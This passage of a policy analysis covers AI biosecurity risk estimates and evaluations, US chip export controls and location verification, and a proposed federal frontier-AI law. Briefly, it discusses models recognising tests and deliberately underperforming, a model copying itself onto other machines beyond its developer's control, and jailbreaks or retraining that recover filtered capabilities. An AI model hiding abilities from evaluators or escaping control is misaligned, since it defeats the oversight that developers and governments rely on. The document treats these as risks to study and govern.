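But 1.3 million is well below the 2.5 million deaths he estimates for an average epidemic. This is because his headline death figures are medians, the middle results of the simulations, although he calls them "expected deaths", a term that normally means an average. His range for deaths in an epidemic runs from 100,000 to 10 million, and a few very large epidemics raise the average far above the median. With 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the same rise in probability would mean over 22,000 extra deaths a year, valued at nearly $200 billion.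 On his assumptions, therefore, his headline estimate probably understates the expected harm by about half.

### Changing one input at a time

The trial in Righetti's scenario would measure only the laboratory success of science and engineering graduates. If only that input changes, rising from 1% to 11%, the annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.16% to about 0.47%. That rise is about a third of the increase in his scenario. The rest comes from his assumptions that AI also doubles the success rate of PhDs, helps people without science degrees, and makes people outside the PhD group twice as willing to try because they are more likely to succeed. These assumptions are plausible, but even a perfect trial of graduates would not test them.

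Righetti's own sensitivity analysis leads to a similar conclusion. Annual deaths stay below 10,000 if he raises only graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, and below 33,000 if he raises only their willingness, to one in a million, more than 30 times his estimate. If he raises both, deaths exceed 100,000 because the two inputs multiply.

Willingness is the most troublesome input. Righetti's range for graduates spans a factor of a hundred, from 0.003 to 0.3 per million. If every group were a tenth as willing as he assumes, the probability after the tests would be 0.1% a year, lower than his present-day estimate. Tests of AI models can't measure willingness, though he thinks government agencies with secret information might narrow the range.

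The success rate outside the laboratory is a smaller uncertainty. Righetti raises the figure for less qualified people to 50% in his text, but in his tables he uses 26% in some places and 33% in others. At 50%, the probability in the AI scenario would be almost 2%.

He also models a more serious scenario, in which AI helps discover new viruses. The annual probability of an epidemic rises only a little further, to 1.3%, but annual deaths reach 52,000 because the epidemics are worse.

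Six biosecurity experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median probability rose from 0.1% a year to 0.6% in the main scenario, and estimated deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. These are close to Righetti's numbers, but the reviewers had read a draft containing his estimates, which may have pulled theirs towards his. They also disagreed a lot with one another, and for some inputs one reviewer's whole range lay above another's.

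The reviewers' combined range for annual deaths ran from 550 to 250,000, and Righetti's own ran from 1,200 to 305,000. His range for the probability of an epidemic was 0.15% to about 13%. At the low end, the risk would be no higher than his central estimate for today, and at the high end the world could expect such an epidemic about every eight years. These ranges are too wide for an official to set a precise limit. They are more useful for showing where people disagree, and for rejecting the idea that a test score by itself measures danger.

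Righetti's policy advice is moderate. He thinks AI that passed both tests would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which includes the death or grave injury of thousands of people, and would justify targeted safeguards. He compares these to seat belts, which made cars safer without a ban. Targeted safeguards fit an incremental programme well, as long as they are ready when a model passes the tests.

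### Thresholds that models crossed early

Righetti had helped run the survey that supplied several of his inputs. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The respondents forecast the risk for 2028, first as things stood and then under 13 scenarios in which AI had gained some capability. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 59% of the experts had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

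The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year at baseline and 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in laboratory experiments. Most respondents didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030. The researchers then gave the test to human virologists and found that OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, already matched the top team. Models had probably also crossed a second threshold, for giving detailed answers to questions about biological threats.

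Measurement worked reasonably well here, since the researchers established within months that a model had passed the test. But the forecast was wrong, and a policy that waits for a threshold needs both accurate measurement and accurate forecasts. If a government had relied on the survey and planned to have new safeguards in force by 2030, a model would have reached the threshold about five years before they were ready. Even a government with an excellent testing agency would have learned of the danger too late to prepare.

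The survey's findings on safeguards were more encouraging. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%, but at only 0.4% with two sets of measures in place. AI companies would keep their frontier models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and large economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On these estimates, the measures would remove about nine tenths of the added risk.

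These are opinions, though, and nobody tested the safeguards. The estimate also depends on rules that are not in place. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that existing US frameworks do not bind all private DNA suppliers, so a malicious buyer can look for a lax one. A company that keeps its model private also cannot control weights that another developer publishes. The survey is better used to argue for adopting such measures early, since their value does not depend on forecasting when a threshold will be reached.

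### STREAM and the reporting of tests

Outsiders need to know how a company tested a model to judge whether it has crossed a threshold. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. The standard draws on advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its first version covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score a model.

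STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups, covering the threat, how the test was built, how testers drew out the model's abilities, how the model scored, how it compared with people, and how the results were interpreted. A company should state, for instance, how many questions the test had and what score would rule a danger in or out. It should also say which safeguards were active, because a model that refuses dangerous questions can look less capable than it is. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the company can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then vouches for it.

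The standard covers only the quality of reporting. A company could meet every criterion by describing a bad test well, but readers would then be much more likely to notice the test's flaws.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate STREAM and were among the most detailed available. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any. No report included an example question, a full account of how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or a description of a concrete finding that would prove the company's conclusion wrong.

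The omissions could change a reader's view of the risk. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. OpenAI used an easier format of the virology test, with one correct answer per question, and reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. When the test's makers required models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

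Of these omissions, the lack of conditions that would prove a conclusion wrong probably matters most for policy. A company can have an incentive not to declare that a model has reached a threshold, as Anthropic admitted about its old safety policy. Having to name the decisive score in advance would make it harder for the company to reinterpret an unwelcome result. GovAI's proposed supervisors could require this.

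### Do the tests predict real harm?

The OpenAI example also illustrates saturation, which occurs when a test becomes too easy to distinguish one model from another. Leading models now score far above expert virologists on the same test, so officials would learn little from a still higher score. Test makers can write harder questions, as they did here by changing the format, but the new scores are then hard to compare with old ones or with a threshold already written into a rule.

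A larger problem is that answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks over eight weeks. One group had the internet, and the other also had AI models from the summer of 2025, some without biosecurity safeguards. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 5.2% of the people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

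If the groups were about equal in size, these percentages correspond to four people and five, so the trial provides no evidence that AI made novices worse. It provides some evidence against a large benefit, since by a rough calculation the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 7. Righetti's threshold is a gain of 10 points, so the models of mid-2025 had probably not reached it, although his version of the trial would last three months and use a different task.

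The result surprised the 77 experts and superforecasters who had tried to predict it. Their median forecast for the group with AI was 27%, and the virologists' was 40%. Forecasters had earlier underestimated how soon AI would reach high benchmark scores, but this time they overestimated how much it would help in practice. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the result, the median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%.

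The first of those figures, 0.3%, is surprisingly low. Experts in the earlier survey said the risk would rise from a baseline of 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched the best virologists on the test. AI had done so before the second survey, yet the second panel also estimated 0.3%. The panels and definitions differed somewhat, but people may also take a threshold less seriously once a model has passed it. A rule that triggers safeguards automatically would guard against this, but it would sometimes trigger them because of a poor test.

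Other evidence suggests more danger. According to Asia Times, the company Scale AI and the nonprofit SecureBio found that novices with AI were four times as accurate on biosecurity-related tasks, such as finding faults in laboratory protocols, and in some areas did better than trained experts. This conflicts less with the laboratory trial if AI helps people more with working out what to do than with doing it by hand. But Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute the importance of such practical skill and argue that safety assessments that rely on it create a false sense of security. If they are right, the written tests are a better guide to danger than the laboratory trial suggests.

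The best way to address doubts about benchmarks is to run more trials with people. A trial measures practical help directly, and the second panel treated it as informative. Their median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a repeat found that AI raised success from 5% to 25%. But trials are slow. This one took eight weeks in the laboratory alone, and the models it tested are now more than a year old, so its results are weak evidence about those on sale in late 2026. The forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, but their record on both kinds of test gives little reason to rely on these forecasts.

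A model that recognises a test could behave differently in it, by hiding an ability or acting more cautiously than in ordinary use. The problem is worst for tests of conduct, such as whether a model deceives its users, because they are meant to show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested. Biological tests mostly measure what a model can do for someone who asks, so it would have to underperform deliberately to distort them. Testers can make that harder by training a copy of the model to do its best on the task. Trials with novices also help, because weeks of ordinary laboratory questions look less like a test. Neither method proves that a model has shown everything it can do, so a low score is much weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

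### Coding agents and biological tools

Most of these tests examine a language model by itself. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black question whether that is enough. GovAI published the analysis on 20 April 2026 as its authors' own view. They write that biosecurity researchers had divided AI risks into two groups. Language models could give novices knowledge that only specialists used to have, and specialised biological models could let experts do more than before.

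Coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, weaken this division because a novice can ask one to operate the specialised tools. Researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, also say that agents may reduce the expertise needed to use these tools. *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, reports that GovAI's team supported its argument with a small case study in which a non-expert used a coding agent to adapt a biological AI model. The case study shows that this is possible, but not how often it would succeed or whether anything dangerous would result.

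Agents complicate Righetti's risk model because they could affect several inputs at once. His main scenario assumes that AI helps people make known viruses, so it leaves the chance of an epidemic and its death toll unchanged. If agents enabled novices to use biological design tools effectively, those inputs might rise too, as they do in his more serious scenario. Testing the language model alone would not detect the change, and neither would testing the biological tool with an expert user. Testers would have to examine combinations of agents and tools, and a new tool could make earlier results out of date even if the language model had not changed.

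Agents also threaten some of the safeguards that Righetti recommended in December 2025. He listed data filtering, which removes dangerous material from a model's training data, among the measures that could substantially reduce the risk. Four months later, he and his co-authors warned that agents could help people get around safeguards by modifying harmful biological tools or building new ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, has similar concerns. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) notes that users may be able to recover filtered capabilities through further training, which could weaken any policy that mainly restricts access to particular tools or datasets.

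The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) from NTI, a Washington nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, finds that coding agents have made computational biology more accessible, but that some companies are slowing public access to agents that use biological tools. These limits depend on each company's choices, whereas mandatory screening of DNA orders would apply whichever model or tool a buyer had used. Screening is imperfect, and Righetti's second test partly concerns AI that helps people evade it. But a government can require screening now, without first deciding how capable the latest model is.

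## IAPS's programme for chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and much of IAPS's work aims to make those restrictions tighter and easier to enforce. Officials enforcing them need to know how fast a chip is, where it is going and who will use it. Like DNA screening, chip export controls do not depend on tests of AI models.

### Why compute can be governed

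The argument for governing AI through hardware comes largely from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues, some of them at GovAI. They compared compute with AI's other ingredients, data and algorithms, which anyone can copy almost for free. Chips are easier to control because a seller can withhold them, and a company that runs tens of thousands of them uses so much electricity that it cannot easily hide.

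Very few firms can make advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print their finest patterns. A handful of governments can therefore affect the world's supply. Sastry and colleagues thought governments could use this influence to learn who can build advanced AI, to steer compute towards some uses and away from others, and to enforce rules. They also warned that using it carelessly could invade privacy and concentrate power.

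IAPS compares compute to oil and steel capacity, which were also scarce, concentrated and useful in war. But a chip keeps working for years, whereas oil is used up, so a chip exporter has little leverage over a buyer after delivery.

### Limits on H200 sales

IAPS wants the government to limit licences for the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip from the generation before its Blackwell line. Until 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review. An exporter must now certify that the sale will not delay American orders, that shipments to China will not exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers, and that the recipient will screen anyone who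 uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment.

In *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, IAPS estimated that the cap would start at about 900,000 chips and at first rise by 150,000 a quarter. It described 900,000 chips as about two years of Chinese production. The estimate it cites ranges from 227,400 to 606,400 equivalent chips a year, so 900,000 could be anywhere from one and a half to four years of production.

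IAPS considers the conditions on recipients sound in principle but thinks BIS has almost no means of enforcing them. Nobody can switch off an H200 from abroad, and a buyer that already has several hundred thousand chips has little reason to fear losing the next order. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* adds that Chinese policy deliberately mixes civilian and military technology, and that the Chinese military has issued dozens of tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that shell companies can conceal the real user after import.

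IAPS is less consistent about how much the chips would add. In its memo on the new policy, it says the sales would double China's access to AI compute, but in the later brief it says they would raise China's processing power by over 250% relative to a projection for 2026. A third brief, on rented compute, implies that China already has access to about 1.1 million chips of similar speed, so 900,000 more would add about 80%. The 250% figure requires a baseline of roughly 360,000 chips, close to a single year of Chinese production. An 80% increase would still be large, but Chinese developers would catch up much more slowly than with a 250% increase.

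ARI agrees with IAPS and has opposed sales of the newer Blackwell chips to China. IAPS points out that no law stops the administration from extending the January policy to those chips.

### Catching smugglers

Chips also reach China without a licence. In a joint paper, the Center for a New American Security and IAPS used known cases to estimate how many smuggled chips reached China in 2024 (CNAS 2025). Their median estimate is that these chips made up 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, with a range from 1% to 40%. The range is wide because the researchers had to guess how many cases had gone undiscovered. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News. Newsweek reported that he also said Nvidia had complied with the controls.

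BIS has few resources for this work. IAPS's H200 memo repeats a description of its enforcement as running on "Google searches and Microsoft Excel". The administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, an IAPS report, argues that even this would not fill the gap. The report therefore favours checks that private companies can help carry out and that could start within about a year:

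- Inspectors could visit data centres that receive high-risk shipments.
- Auditors could direct a live video tour, which costs less but which a smuggler might fake with AI-generated video.
- Exporters could search company records for hidden owners before a sale.
- Exporters could compare a buyer's declared use for the chips with its actual business.

BIS could accredit private auditors for some of this, though no accreditation scheme exists yet. Auditors whom exporters choose and pay would have a reason to be lenient, so BIS would need to check some of their work. IAPS also supports the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, the whistleblower bill introduced in Congress in 2025. Rewards could work well because several people usually have to know about a smuggling scheme, and a large reward may be worth more to one of them than a share of the profit.

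### How location verification works

A chip could also help prove where it is. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compares several methods and favours one that measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its stored secret key and sends it back. The server checks the signature to make sure the right chip answered, and records the delay.

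No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Since the message has to go there and back, the greatest possible distance is

distance = (speed of light × delay) ÷ 2,

or 150 kilometres for each millisecond of delay.

Suppose an exporter declares that a chip is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the landmark is nearby in Singapore. If the chip's response arrives after 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the landmark. It is probably within 200, because light travels through optical fibre at about two thirds of its full speed. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a response from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a chip's response to make the chip look further away than it is, but cannot make a response from Shanghai arrive any sooner.

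A slow answer is harder to interpret because the chip may be in China or the network may just be busy, so the server would repeat the test and other landmarks would run it too. The method is also less useful near a border. A 2-millisecond answer to a server in Hanoi could come from a chip in southern China, and officials would need a faster answer or another landmark to rule that out.

According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, IAPS estimates that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. The total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year is less than 3% of the budget requested for BIS. The real cost could be lower, because a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used existing Google servers.

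Security is a bigger problem, because someone who has the chip in hand may be able to extract its secret key, as Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. An ordinary computer in Johor could then respond to location checks in place of a chip in Shanghai. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences instead, and their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small tests. Avellar adds that delay checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. A chip that never responds will arouse suspicion, but an inspector still has to find it.

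The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require security mechanisms of this kind. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* objects that a draft did not say what would happen if users faked the signals, and that such rules could weaken foreign buyers' trust in American chips. Nvidia has campaigned against "backdoors" and "kill switches". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that its text rules out reading it as requiring a kill switch, and that measuring a signal's travel time needs no backdoor. This answers Nvidia's complaint well but does not address faked signals. Even so, smugglers would move fewer chips if they had to extract a key from each one than if they only had to change a shipping label.

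### Chipmaking equipment

Controls on finished chips would achieve less if China could make enough of its own. IAPS therefore wants the United States and its allies to tighten controls on the machines that make chips, which account for 70% to 80% of the $10 billion to $20 billion cost of a new factory. According to IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, China will make only 1% to 2% as many AI chips in 2026 as US companies will. IAPS attributes much of this gap to the existing equipment controls.

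The most effective of these is the Dutch ban on selling EUV machines to China, which the first Trump administration persuaded the Netherlands to adopt in 2019. ASML needed 17 years and €6 billion to make EUV work at commercial scale. China can still buy some older ASML machines, which can make fairly advanced chips with more processing steps and more waste. Huawei has used networks of affiliated companies to get around restrictions on its own purchases.

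Closing these gaps takes slow diplomacy. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main multilateral agreement on such exports, operates by consensus and includes Russia, so Washington has to negotiate with the Netherlands and Japan directly. McGuire (2025) noted in congressional testimony that the administration's own AI Action Plan had called for closing loopholes in the equipment controls. A year later, there had been less visible progress on this request than on the one about rented compute. BIS's November 2026 rule tightened checks on factories that make chips for unapproved designers, but none of its main changes concerned equipment.

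### Rented compute

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it rents over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia or the United States. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites reports that Chinese companies may rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100 chips, which would raise the compute available to China by about 60%.

In a series of opinions since 2009, BIS had said that it had no authority over cloud services, because renting out a computer does not export it. The Remote Access Security Act would give it that authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), and it was still moving through Congress in late July (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026). In early December Congress was also considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence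 bill, the Washington Sun reported.

IAPS thinks the Senate's version is too narrow. It covers companies that rent bare machines but not those that train a model on a managed service, where the provider also runs the software. A Chinese developer could therefore avoid the rule by using a managed service, which is also more convenient. The House version seems to go much further and cover finished software, which could let BIS control foreigners' access to American AI models. The government had already tried something like this when the Commerce Secretary wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to transfer its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals. IAPS could not tell whether the letter's legal basis covered remote use, but Anthropic shut off access anyway. If Congress wants BIS to have such a power, IAPS would prefer that Congress grant it explicitly and set limits.

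IAPS had also asked BIS to publish a rule on cloud compute without waiting for Congress, as part of a "policy escalation framework" for dealing with rentals. BIS issued such a rule in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips they know will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres already providing that much compute to such companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-owned buyers.

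The rule counts compute as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. IAPS estimates that DeepSeek would need 280,000 of them to match xAI's Colossus 2, one of the largest American data centres, as it stood in March 2026, so no company could rent frontier-scale compute in one place without crossing the threshold. A developer could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres, which might be enough to run models for customers but would be a poor way to train a large one. BIS could tighten the rule by lowering the threshold or adding countries.

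The rule does not replace the bill. BIS based the rule on its existing power over chip exports, which gives it much less control over chips that never leave the United States. Carnegie Endowment (2026) had warned that restrictions on foreign data centres alone would encourage Chinese firms to rent from American ones. The threat to existing foreign data centres also works only on those that want more American chips.

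IAPS would prohibit remote access to controlled chips. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* instead recommends that cloud companies check the identity of customers who use a lot of compute, and that governments use this information to target particular users "rather than broadly restricting access". GovAI's researchers have also looked at ways to promote American AI exports. GovAI's approach has one clear advantage over selling H200s to China, because a cloud company can cut off a suspicious customer the same day. But the company has to recognise that customer, and the Chinese buyers who most want to avoid notice are the most likely to use a shell company.

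### The argument that a lead buys time

IAPS says that these measures would preserve the US advantage in AI and keep advanced technology from the Chinese military. People who worry about catastrophic risk often add that American developers with a long lead could slow down to solve a safety problem without letting China overtake them. IAPS's summaries of its export work do not make this argument, so attributing it to IAPS is an inference from its wider concern with AI risk.

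The argument works only if controls limit Chinese compute, less compute leaves Chinese models further behind, and American companies use the extra time for safety.

There is strong evidence that American AI chips are ahead of China's. McGuire testified in November 2025 that the best American chip was five times better than the best Chinese one, and Feith (2026) told senators in June that Chinese chips were falling further behind. But these comparisons leave out the foreign chips that Chinese developers buy, rent or obtain through smuggling, which give them far more compute than domestic production alone would. This is why IAPS cares so much about gaps in the export controls.

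It is less clear that the compute gap produces a large gap between models. According to Newsday, a Stanford report found in spring 2026 that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". By December the best Chinese models with public weights were some months behind the leading American ones, and American companies had stronger unreleased models. A lead of months is small for such a large difference in chip production. One reason is that Chinese developers can learn from American models by training on their answers, which chip controls do not prevent.

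Compute may matter more from now on. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to chips in foreign data centres. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, as central to the current debate over controls. If AI does much of the research, a country with more chips can run more artificial researchers and more experiments, so its lead could grow. Recursive self-improvement would also leave less time to react to a dangerous result.

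The argument is weakest on how the lead would be used for safety. Suppose the most advanced American company is six months ahead of its best Chinese competitor and needs four months to fix a safety problem. It could pause to fix the problem and still be ahead of China. But if another American company is only one month behind, the first company will lose its domestic lead after one month, and export controls don't prevent that. The lead over China is useful for safety only if American developers slow down together, which would probably require a government order or an agreement among the companies.

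### Leaks, self-reliance and racing

Only the upper end of the CNAS estimate supports critics who think the controls leak too much to be worthwhile. Even if smuggled chips supplied 10% of China's new training compute, the controls still made advanced chips much scarcer than they would have been in an open market. Legal sales are a more serious leak, since one policy could let in 900,000 chips. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment writes in Transformer that location verification makes sense only if the US government "cares about restricting China's chip access", and that this may not remain true for long. Rhodium expects policy to fall between strict enforcement and making deals with China. In that case, IAPS's technical proposals could succeed completely and still achieve little, because they can enforce a restriction only while the government wants to keep it.

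Another criticism is that controls speed up Chinese self-reliance by guaranteeing customers for companies such as Huawei. The Chinese debate provides some support for this, since some people in China evidently see American chips as a threat to their own industry. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, by Wang and Delach, describes commentators who disagree about whether to buy H200s for faster progress now or do without them and build up domestic suppliers. IAPS would reply that China is already trying to replace the whole foreign supply chain, and that a shortage of advanced chipmaking machines holds it back more than a shortage of customers. That seems right for the next few years, because extra orders cannot quickly produce an EUV machine. Over 15 years, though, they could pay for a lot of research.

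Export controls are most useful if extremely powerful AI arrives soon, before China can replace the equipment it cannot buy, and least useful if it takes decades. The programme therefore does not depend on slow AI progress, even though it is incremental. Limits on chip sales and rentals could affect Chinese training within months, whereas tighter equipment controls might take years to affect chip production. The controls do not require anyone to measure what a model can do, but they do assume that the most capable models will continue to need large amounts of compute.

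The concern about racing is harder to answer. If the United States treats AI as a contest, China's government may put more money into it and become less willing to discuss common safety rules. When the White House accused Chinese companies of copying American models in April 2026, China's embassy spoke of "unjustified suppression". In the United States, a company that wants to avoid safety rules can argue that they would help China. Supporters of controls can reply that both countries were competing before October 2022, and that China has more reason to negotiate if it expects to stay behind. Both effects are plausible, and no one has good evidence of their relative size. But appealing to competition creates a problem for IAPS in particular, because the language that wins support for export controls in Washington also makes it harder to argue that the United States should use its lead to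 slow down.

### A hedge against some risks

Avellar writes that the checks developed for export controls could also help to monitor future international agreements on AI, which may become necessary as the risks grow. Two IAPS researchers co-wrote *Verification for International AI Governance* (Trager, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), which examines how countries could check each other's compliance. If governments decided to slow AI development together, they would need to know where the large groups of chips were, and having location checks already in place would save some of the time needed to set them up.

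The system would need changes before it could do that job. Export checks are meant to find American chips that have gone to the wrong place. Checks under an agreement between the United States and China would also have to cover Chinese-made chips and American data centres, and both sides would have to trust the servers and the inspectors. These checks would have to establish what the chips were doing, which delay measurements cannot show. Avellar's checks on use mostly compare a customer's declarations with public records, so they would not reveal a secret training run.

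None of these measures helps if an American company loses control of its own model. The company could buy its chips legally, keep them where it said they were, rent none to Chinese customers, and pass every other check in IAPS's export programme while a model it did not understand copied itself onto other machines. Export controls might even leave the company with more chips, since the January policy requires exporters to serve American customers first. Someone who expects the worst danger to come from inside the leading American companies therefore needs domestic rules as well.

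## ARI's blueprint for federal rules

ARI published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its blueprint for a federal law on frontier AI, on 10 August 2026. ARI's press release, Rocco's *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*, linked the timing to recent cyber incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The blueprint addresses a danger that chip controls miss, which comes from models that American companies build legally and use internally. Federal officials would set safety standards, check that developers meet them and, in an emergency, stop a developer's work.

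### The rules that already exist

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety, but three states have. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require large developers to publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce their models' risks. The laws are about catastrophes, which state bills define as more than 50 to 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, according to CSIS. SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. The Paypers, a trade news site, reported in November that the RAISE Act will apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

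Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three state laws that requires outside checks. Annual independent audits will begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Legislators in California and New York considered requiring third-party checks but removed the requirement, so developers there need only disclose whether they used any. None of the three laws contains the shutdown requirement that made an earlier California bill, SB 1047, so controversial. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

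Federal review of frontier models is officially voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 lets the National Security Agency decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, and developers may then submit those systems for review before release. In the same month, however, the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. ARI's short paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published a few days before the blueprint, called this a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". Because the government was already stopping some models without published criteria, ARI's plan would partly replace an informal power with one that has rules and a judge.

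On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a safety accord. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their AI tools from hacking other systems "in unintended ways" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". On 3 December the companies accepted deadlines. Each must have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by 31 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. The accord has no penalties for missing a deadline (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives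 Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026).

### The May request: no review, no contract

ARI had asked for firmer oversight before the executive order came out. In its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), dated 11 May, it urged the president to make federal contracts conditional on a safety review. CAISI would develop the tests, and a company would have to complete them and get approval for release before it could win contracts. ARI also wanted the administration to use the Defense Production Act to require reports on cyber and weapons risks.

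The president could take these steps without Congress, which is their main advantage. But a company with mostly private customers could give up federal contracts and skip the review. A review before release also would not cover models that a company keeps for itself. ARI acknowledged this second gap, noting that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos. It called pre-release checks "necessary but insufficient" and asked for incident reports on unreleased models as well as released ones.

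The letter also proposed protections against political abuse. Officials from an agency that was suing a company, or was in a contract dispute with it, would not review that company's models. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, could audit the reviews. The order that followed in June made participation voluntary, so ARI's call for a binding law had still not been met in August.

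### Who and what the blueprint covers

ARI's blueprint covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and that have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. ARI expects only a handful of companies to meet both conditions.

In May ARI had preferred dollar thresholds of $100 million a year in compute for frontier training or $500 million a year in AI revenue. It argued that thresholds based only on a model's characteristics could soon become obsolete, because models also gain ability from the software around them. The August version brings back a FLOP threshold and requires both conditions to be met, so it is narrower. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, a single training run at the FLOP threshold costs less than $100 million, so a company that did one such run and little else would not be covered.

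Because compute is an imperfect guide to capability, the regulator would review the FLOP figure on a fixed schedule. With CAISI's help, it would eventually adopt a definition based on what models can do. ARI does not propose a similar review of the $100 million figure, although cheaper training would weaken that condition too.

"Deployment" in the blueprint includes a developer's internal use of its own models. Each developer's safety framework must cover five domains:

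1. chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
2. offensive cyber capability;
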